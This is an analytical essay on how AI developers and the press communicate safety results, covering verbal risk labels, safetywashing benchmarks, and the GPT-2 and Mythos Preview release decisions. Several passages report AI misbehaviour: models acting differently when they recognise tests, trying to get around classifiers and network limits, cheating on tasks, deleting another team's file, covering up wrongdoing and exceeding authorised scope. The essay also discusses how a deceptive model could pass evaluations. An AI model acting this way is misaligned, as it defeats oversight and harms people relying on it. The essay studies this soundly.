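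A reader can infer that Anthropic became less confident about its models as a group, but not how much less. The sentences announcing the ratings give no probabilities, so the change could be from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 900, or from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The risk had also risen earlier without a change of label. According to itbb's *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, Anthropic described the risk for Mythos Preview in April as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar qualification, and so does the fuller rating of Opus 5 that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Someone who followed only the label would have missed the April increase and might have attributed the September one to the wrong model.

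### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches numbers to its words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the words meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, with "very likely" read as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. The answers also varied widely between people, partly in line with their views on climate change. A later study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries found the same shift towards 50%, and printing the numerical range next to the word reduced it.

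If people read AI risk ratings in the same way, "very low" may alarm them more than the company intends, and vague labels may reassure people less than is commonly suspected. Differences between readers seem the more serious problem, since people who trust AI companies may understand "low" quite differently from people who don't.

The ambiguity grows when an argument combines several verbal probabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports its rating with a series of claims, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose a reader applies the IPCC's upper limit of 10% to the first claim and takes the second to mean 60%. That leaves up to a 4% chance (10% × 40%) that the misalignment exists and the harm from it isn't mitigated, which hardly anybody would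 call low. If the reader instead takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000, the result is 0.04%. Anthropic probably means something closer to the second reading, but the words are compatible with both.

A yes-or-no conclusion can hide uncertainty even when there is a numerical estimate. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it concluded that using the model had not doubled the pace of its AI research, an increase that would have met its threshold. But thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Anthropic's estimate was 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. A day later, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, but someone who read only the first would have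 wrongly thought that the company had not met its threshold.

### "Safer than its predecessor"

Developers often avoid absolute labels by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The post adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic usually builds these evaluations itself, and it ran most of the tests of Opus 5.

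Whether a model appears safer than others can depend on which test is used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. But according to Anthropic's card, when the model was tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so the low refusal rate may be partly a trade-off. Anyone who simply calls Opus 5.5 "safer" has decided that the behavioural audit matters more than the agent tests.

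A model described as "safer" can still carry more risk. Anthropic's post defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not its capabilities. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high. Anthropic said roughly this about Mythos Preview, which it described as its best-aligned model to date but riskier than its predecessors.

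A safety score can go up for the wrong reason, even on the behaviour it's supposed to measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic considers refusing a failure when a user is in crisis. The article's title is noticeably sharper than that of the post it covers. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives another of Anthropic's examples, in which an AI judge rates a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning.

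Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model internally treated the scenario as a test and let that shape a substantive choice: 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing and objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a better audit score is hard to interpret.

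A safety test whose scores don't match behavior in real use probably still has some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test understated how often these models respected warnings, but models that scored better on it still tended to do better in real use. This is a good argument for comparisons, which may be reliable where an absolute score isn't, as long as readers know what the developer compared.

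### Percentages of what?

Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, says that attempts by Opus 5.5 to exceed the limits set for it fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5, and that the remaining attempts were minor and reported by the model itself. The article doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 20% to 3% of difficult scenarios would be a big change in behaviour, while the same percentage fall from 0.01% would prevent 85 attempts in every million scenarios.

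The lower figure is plausible. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally included attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access. This rate comes from real use, so it may not be the base for the 85%. Absolute rates can also mislead on their own, since "fewer than 0.01%" sounds negligible but would allow nearly 100,000 attempts in a billion completions.

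A writer comparing two percentages has even more choice. The refusal rate for forbidden cyber requests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. That is a rise of 32.5 percentage points, or 55%, and a 79% fall in requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI gave the two plain figures, so readers could work out the rest. Journalists sometimes mix up these options. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* described a lead of 66.4% to 57.9% on a coding test as "8.5% higher efficiency". The lead is 8.5 percentage points, or about 15%, and the test measures success at tasks rather than efficiency.

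### "Conservatively" and "sufficient"

In July, Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes its lower biological threshold, which covers help with making known weapons. It noted that Opus 5 was more capable than models it had "conservatively treated" as passing. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has" these capabilities. Three weeks later it went back to "we treat" for Opus 5.5, whose biology test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1.

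Readers take the statement that a model "has" a dangerous capability as a finding, while "conservatively treated as having" it suggests that the model is probably harmless and the company is being careful. But a precaution implies no particular probability of danger. A developer that restricts models when that probability exceeds 1% could honestly call a restriction precautionary whether it put the probability at 2% or 45%.

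Anthropic explains that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed it, so the company may discuss this in less detail. That is a decent reason to leave the question open for Anthropic's own decision, but it's less helpful for a health ministry that wants to know whether such models can already help people make weapons.

Other phrases leave out who made the judgment. The phrase "deemed intolerable", from the Seoul commitments, hides the fact that developers decide what is intolerable. Anthropic's August report includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", which leaves out for whom it is sufficient and by what standard. The company's cards are often clearer about this. Of the biology verdict on Mythos 5.1, it wrote "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty", which makes clear that the verdict was a judgment and that the company made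 it.

### Grades and trackers

Outside organisations make similar choices when they score AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes letter grades in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI got a C. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might surpass humans. In an overall grade, good marks for publishing information can offset a D in existential safety, and how much they should offset it is a value judgment.

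Readers also interpret letter grades as they would in school. To an American reader, Anthropic's C+ is a pass, while the 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave the company's safety framework is a clear fail. The two scores measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a headline with the C+ would leave a very different impression from one with the 34%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, scores 17 tests separately, which avoids the problem of averaging them together. The score for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, got the most attention. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%.

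An average of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats very rarely everywhere, or that it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles that scenario should expect a good deal of cheating. If we treated the 25 scenarios as a random sample of tasks, cheating in one of them would be compatible with a model that cheats in anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of tasks. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, but we can conclude almost nothing from the gap between Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%.

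The news coverage lost some of these details. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% "of scenarios", which would be a fifth of one scenario. In the headline of *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Fakti.bg also promises readers "the most honest ones". But an agent can cheat in this test without lying. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

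Differences in units can also mislead readers. Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack on a model's chemical weapons safeguards succeeds in one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, the published rates cover 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so the two kinds of rate aren't comparable. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

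Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, which also makes AI models. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model did come last on hidden instructions, at 94.3%.

### One outside test, from METR to the news

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR (2026) called its evaluation preliminary. METR had ten business days of access to the model and used five tasks. It said it did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

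| Where | Wording | What readers learn about METR's test |
|---|---|---|
| METR's summary | "preliminary", with its scope and exclusions | What METR tested and what it didn't |
| Summary of Anthropic's card | "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination" | Outsiders' findings on AI research fitted Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's launch post | "tested before release by external evaluators" | METR was one of the testers |
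| Business Today's article | "tested thoroughly, including by outside evaluators" | METR took part in thorough safety testing |
| Headline of that article | "new lower cost AI model" | Nothing |

The launch post mentions the outside evaluators in its introduction, just before the result of the behavioural audit, but doesn't suggest that METR ran the audit. The Business Today article mentions the evaluators under safety, then quotes Anthropic in the next sentence on how much less likely the model is to act outside its boundaries. A reader could easily think that METR had checked this, though METR had explicitly left it out. This misreading could arise without anyone writing anything false about METR's test. Each step in the chain dropped a detail, and the magazine added "thoroughly", a word that METR's own account doesn't support.

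"Externally reviewed" is another phrase that can describe very different amounts of scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the argument behind the "low" rating. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

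*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends two questions from scientific journal clubs for reading AI evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Both questions work well on METR's summary, but by the time the result reaches the news, readers no longer have the information to answer either.

### Experiments with AI messages

A few studies have tested how messages about AI risk affect people. The largest is probably *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms.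 The experiments are good evidence that headlines can influence opinions about AI, but they don't show how readers respond to different descriptions of the same result, because the headlines covered different subjects.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%.

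That comparison makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed the most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

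Opinions clearly moved during the event, but the survey can't isolate the effect of framing. It had no control group, and the audience heard an hour of arguments, counterarguments and questions. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after such a talk.

No published experiment seems to have tested the language of system cards. Researchers could easily do this by giving randomly chosen groups the same evidence about Opus 5.5 with the rating "low", "low rather than very low", or a numerical range, and then asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. Judging by the climate studies, people who read the same word would give very different answers.

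## Do safety announcements serve the companies that make them?

Critics make two opposite charges about AI companies' safety announcements. One is that companies present weak evidence as reassurance so they can release models and avoid regulation. The other is that they advertise danger to make their models seem capable, since a model that could shut down a power grid would have to be very capable. Both charges can be true of the same company, but they lead to different predictions.

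If companies mainly want to reassure people, they are likely to favour tests that their models would pass anyway, and test results are unlikely to stop many releases. If they mainly want to advertise danger, independent testers are likely to find less danger than the companies announced, and the companies' precautions are unlikely to burden their business much.

### Safety scores that rise on their own

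Safetywashing means presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they aren't. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines one way this can happen. A company trains a bigger model, the model scores higher on a "safety" benchmark because it is better at nearly everything, and the company reports the higher score as progress on safety.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they scored 26 chat models on twelve capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings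 are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
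| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally, for example in loan decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written to get forbidden answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

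A company could present a model as better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it's right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose a weak model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and a strong model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the weak model's Brier score is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the strong model's is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), where lower is better. Among the chat models tested, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

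A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The paper doesn't show that companies set out to mislead anyone. It names public relations as one cause of safetywashing, but it didn't measure motives. In its best example of misuse, Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that part only as an ordinary question-answering exercise for comparison.

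Some practice has since improved, though not necessarily because of the paper. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers had also used to study AI supervision, had a 77.7% correlation with capability, and Anthropic lists it under capabilities in its card for Mythos Preview. The refusal tests that OpenAI cited for Astra resemble the jailbreak tests, on which more capable models did slightly worse in 2024. Astra's higher refusal rate is therefore probably not just a by-product of greater capability, although the 2024 correlation came from much weaker models and may no longer hold.

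### What a deceptive model's card would look like

Another complaint is that a system card for a deceptive model could look much like one for a safe model, a problem better benchmarks wouldn't solve. A model with goals to hide would try to behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Companies also use test results to guide training. If a company adjusts each model until it passes, every model the company releases will have passed, including any that only learned to recognise the tests.

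Good results are evidence of safety only to the extent that a deceptive model would have been less likely than a safe one to produce them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that a safe model would pass the tests 95% of the time. A reader of the card sees the same pass whether a deceptive model would pass 80% or 20% of the time, but the pass lowers the chance of deception only to 8.6% in the first case and to 2.3% in the second.

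Testing many earlier versions of a model makes good safety results more credible, because a deceptive model would have had to hide its goals before it was good at hiding anything. Reporting bad results also makes the good ones more credible. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes reckless actions by early versions, cases where the model covered up wrongdoing, experiments on whether it internally recognised that it was being tested, and problems in Anthropic's own safety processes. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left most of this out. But Anthropic's statement that the model was its best-aligned yet "by essentially all available measures" doesn't prove that it is well aligned, since a sufficiently deceptive model might also do well on those measures.

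### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics have accused AI companies of using danger to advertise their models since at least GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version about 8% as large. OpenAI called this an experiment, wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model.

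The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but refused it to academics. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while the only risk assessment OpenAI had published was a list of bullet points. Outsiders therefore had little means of checking whether the alarm was justified. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media was easier to generate than ever before and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

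OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August, it still planned to release the full model, but said that misuse of the latest version or a research partner's findings could change that. By November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public.

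OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but nine months without evident misuse are weaker evidence of that than they seem. During that time, OpenAI had released only smaller versions of the model to the public, and it admitted that it couldn't be aware of all threats. One of its partners had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

Withholding the model may also have achieved little, since several people had reproduced GPT-2 by August. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful for such an easily copied model but might set a good precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".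 His view seems about right, because OpenAI's precaution was defensible but the publicity went far beyond the evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had a more specific reason to withhold Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete attack. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic wanted important software to be repaired before models with similar abilities spread.

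Anthropic published more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and it described three that the software's maintainers had since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to the machine. For many flaws that hadn't been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, and a company that had been bluffing would have a hard time producing details that did.

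In the model's system card, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covers only misaligned models, automated research, and two categories of chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out cyberattacks, the danger that had led Anthropic to withhold the model, because the company's safety framework no longer covered them. A separate chapter of the card discusses them. Someone could accurately quote the card to show either that the model was low-risk or that it was too dangerous to release.

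Critics saw the announcement as publicity. Entrepreneur reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which the magazine explains as using safety warnings as a marketing strategy. The term usually means bending regulation to a company's advantage, and a company can do either without the other. The Glasswing announcement does contain some policy advocacy. In it, Anthropic argues that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI and invites other companies to help it set industry standards. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading all model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors, while granting that not everything in them is false.

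The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release". He points out that some of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. He also notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it announced Mythos, and that it began selling the model two months later.

The second release fits this pattern. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. But a sincerely cautious company would also withhold a model, build safeguards and then release it, and in April Anthropic had said it would develop safeguards so that it could eventually offer models of this class widely. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers that filter dangerous requests and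 answers, so its release doesn't show that the model was harmless without them. The rise in valuation doesn't settle the question either, because investors would pay more for a company with a much better model even if nobody was frightened of it.

### Was Mythos Preview as dangerous as announced?

Marcus also argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, citing the writer Ramez Naam, that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broad measure of AI ability. Anthropic, though, judged the model's gains to be above the company's own previous trend. Both may be right, because a big jump from one company's last model can be ordinary progress for the industry.

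A model can also follow the general trend and still be unusually good at hacking, which is what Anthropic had warned about. AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly, and AISI's May results put the model well above trend. Marcus has a stronger case when he argues that the results don't show an important step towards general superintelligence.

He also objects that METR's time horizons, which caused much of the excitement, require only 50% success. That is a low standard for software that has to work every time, though not for an attacker who can keep trying. But METR's coding tasks don't measure how often attacks succeed.

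Independent tests therefore support Anthropic's central claim that the model was unusually good at attacking software, but not everything that people said about it. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could take down a well-protected power grid. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that security experts took the capabilities seriously but didn't all accept the most alarming claims. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in some of its runs, which made Mythos Preview look less exceptional but bore out Anthropic's prediction that these abilities would soon spread.

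So it is hard to argue that the danger of Mythos Preview was invented, and somewhat easier to argue that the danger of GPT-2 was exaggerated. In both cases the warning also brought the company attention, and it could have done so whether or not the company believed it.

### Precautions that cost something

A company that didn't believe its warning would still withhold a model if the publicity were worth more than the lost sales. Withholding a model is therefore better evidence that a company believes its warning when doing so costs more than the company could gain from it.

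GPT-2 does poorly by this standard, because OpenAI wasn't selling it. Mythos Preview does somewhat better. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, though credits for its own product probably cost it less than their face value. It also planned to charge for the restricted model. Once the credits ran out, participants, including some of the world's largest companies, were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the $10 and $50 that *Behold Mythos!* gives for Fable 5.

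OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is harder to explain as marketing. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike a warning that a model is too good at hacking, which makes it sound powerful, this finding makes the model less appealing to buyers. The decision is also evidence that internal tests can stop a release.

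OpenAI had selfish reasons for caution as well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, another incident could have hurt it far more than a delay. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Shelving the earlier model was still a useful precaution for the public, even if OpenAI took it partly to protect itself.

### Promises that became easier to keep

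In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads version 3.0 of the policy as promising that Anthropic will hold back for safety on its own only when it is ahead of its competitors. If competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises at least to match them. The policy doesn't clearly cover a close competitor with weaker safeguards, which thezvi considers the most likely situation. Anthropic's reason for the change is that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

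That argument could well be correct, but a company that simply wanted more freedom would make it too. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted to remove an obstacle to its new model, but doesn't prove it, because a major policy usually takes months to rewrite. Outsiders would need internal messages or testimony from the people involved to establish the motive, and they rarely get either.

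Anthropic's new safety policy replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and thezvi objects that Anthropic also decides whether its argument is strong. The policy adds some checks by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to have its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. The reports can't block a release by themselves, which weakens them as a constraint but, as thezvi concedes, probably makes them more honest. A company has less reason to play down a risk if admitting it won't stop a launch.

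Mythos Preview shows the change in practice. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily taking a costly precaution, but it could also have released the model to everyone the next day without breaking a promise.

### Other people's interests

The companies' critics have interests too. Sacks works for a government that makes AI policy, and Marcus has a newsletter and a long record of scepticism about AI to defend. EFF campaigns for open access to information, so its criticism of OpenAI's secrecy was predictable. These interests don't show that the critics are wrong. Anyone can check EFF's complaint about the bullet points by reading OpenAI's announcement. Marcus also made a forecast that could prove him wrong when he said Mythos Preview would complete fewer than 20% of the tasks on the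 Remote Labor Index, a test of online work.

Most of the people who wrote *Safetywashing* worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI and also builds benchmarks. If they were promoting their own work, their benchmarks should have done well. WMDP, which the Center helped create, did well, and the paper harshly criticizes alignment theory, a rival approach to safety research. But ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which the paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create, both did badly. ImageNet-A, a test of image recognition, had a 97.9% correlation with capability.

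Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute may find it easier to attract donors and attention when companies look reckless. If so, the Institute would probably give low grades whatever the companies do. People with no stake in the outcome could test this by grading the same companies on the same indicators.

Evaluators face pressure both to understate and to overstate risks. METR has a reason to be gentle with companies because it needs access to their models, but it still rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research. AISI has the opposite incentive, because a government institute that tests for dangerous abilities matters more if models have them. Even so, it was open about the limits of its simulation.

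Governments want different things from safety results. Officials have a reason to call a warning marketing if they oppose regulation, and to repeat it if they want a larger cybersecurity budget. An adviser to one government dismissed the warning about Mythos Preview as self-serving, while another government's institute tested the model. The test is better evidence than the dismissal about how dangerous the model is, whatever either government hoped to find.

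## Should technical experts define the risk question for the public?

Governments, campaigners and companies all have something to gain from how people see AI risk. But even if a disinterested, well-funded public laboratory did all the testing, it would be unclear whether its scientists should decide how much danger everyone else has to accept, or even which dangers to test for. Critics who think they shouldn't are objecting to technocratic framing, which presents a question of public values as a technical one for experts to settle.

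The complaint is much older than today's AI. *The Concept of Risk* (1980), a dissertation on nuclear safety, argued that the "factual tone" of risk analysis hides questions of value that people ought to debate on clear social and ethical grounds. With AI, critics complain about who has the right to decide, what experts measure, and whose knowledge they use. These complaints need separate answers because a company might have no right to set society's tolerance for risk and still be the best judge of whether its model can break into a browser.

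### Who has the right to decide?

Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that democratic bodies should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. In their account, a society must first decide how much risk it will tolerate before engineers can derive thresholds and test whether a system meets them. They say that nobody with public authority has done this for AI, so developers use their own risk tolerance, which amounts to deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

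Khlaaf and West take their view of the expert's role from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. By their account, Starr held that technologists in a democracy have finished their job once they have quantified the risks. He saw experts who go on to make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

Quantifying a harm leaves open how to value it. One of Starr's examples compares one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. Both total 365 days, but under what Starr called an individual value system, each further day is worse for the same person than the last. If the first day counts as one unit of harm, the second as two, and so on, the single person's year totals 66,795 units, while the 365 separate days total only 365. A doctor can count the days but has no special authority to choose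 the value system. California's lawmakers made a similar choice when they limited "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, but voters can remove them for it, which they can't do to OpenAI's leadership.

Khlaaf and West also object that developers use the terms of safety engineering without its discipline. In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a threshold set earlier, for a specific use. They say Google DeepMind's framework also uses the safety case to set the threshold, so the same people choose the threshold and argue that the model has met it.

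For contrast, they give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is a bit unfair, since OpenAI's test used requests designed to trick the model, and refusals aren't Astra's only safeguard. But an engineer using these levels has to say which one the job requires, and OpenAI published no such requirement for Astra.

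Other parts of their argument are weaker. They write mainly about military AI and treat dangerous capabilities as speculative, which is hard to maintain for hacking now that Astra has broken into a current browser and an operating system. They also describe "AI safety" organisations as helping to speed up adoption, although some of them want development to stop. And "taken over" isn't quite right, because governments did little to keep the decision for themselves. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit at which companies promised to write their own thresholds.

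Democracies routinely let experts decide what risks are acceptable. Drug regulators decide which side effects patients may be exposed to, and few people would prefer to hold a public vote on every drug. Read strictly, Starr's rule would forbid this. The arrangement is tolerable because a legislature gave the regulators the job, courts can overturn their decisions, and they have no financial stake in the drugs they review. AI developers have no such mandate and earn money when they release a model. The legitimacy objection is therefore strong against companies and fairly weak against public experts acting under a law, and it doesn't apply to measurement.

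Another reply is that only the companies know enough. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, accept that technical expertise is mostly in private hands and that private engineers make the detailed design decisions. That is a good reason to involve companies in testing but a poor reason to let them set the risk tolerance, because someone who can build a browser exploit is no better qualified than a nurse to judge how many hospital shutdowns are acceptable in exchange for better software.

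Governments can also narrow the gap by hiring, as Mulligan and Bamberger recommend. The Biden administration recruited more than 250 people with AI-related skills. Mulligan held a senior technology post in that administration, so she is not a neutral judge of its record, but AISI's work also supports hiring. A public institute can run demanding tests if it has the staff and the companies give it access.

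Security is a reason to restrict who checks the details of a measurement, but it has little bearing on who decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI can't publish a working attack on a browser, and nobody should publish instructions for making a virus. But people don't need to see the code to say how often they would accept a successful attack on a hospital. Secrecy can still make that decision harder, because people who hear only vague descriptions of a disaster will struggle to judge how bad it would be. A company can also cite security when it simply doesn't want to discuss something.

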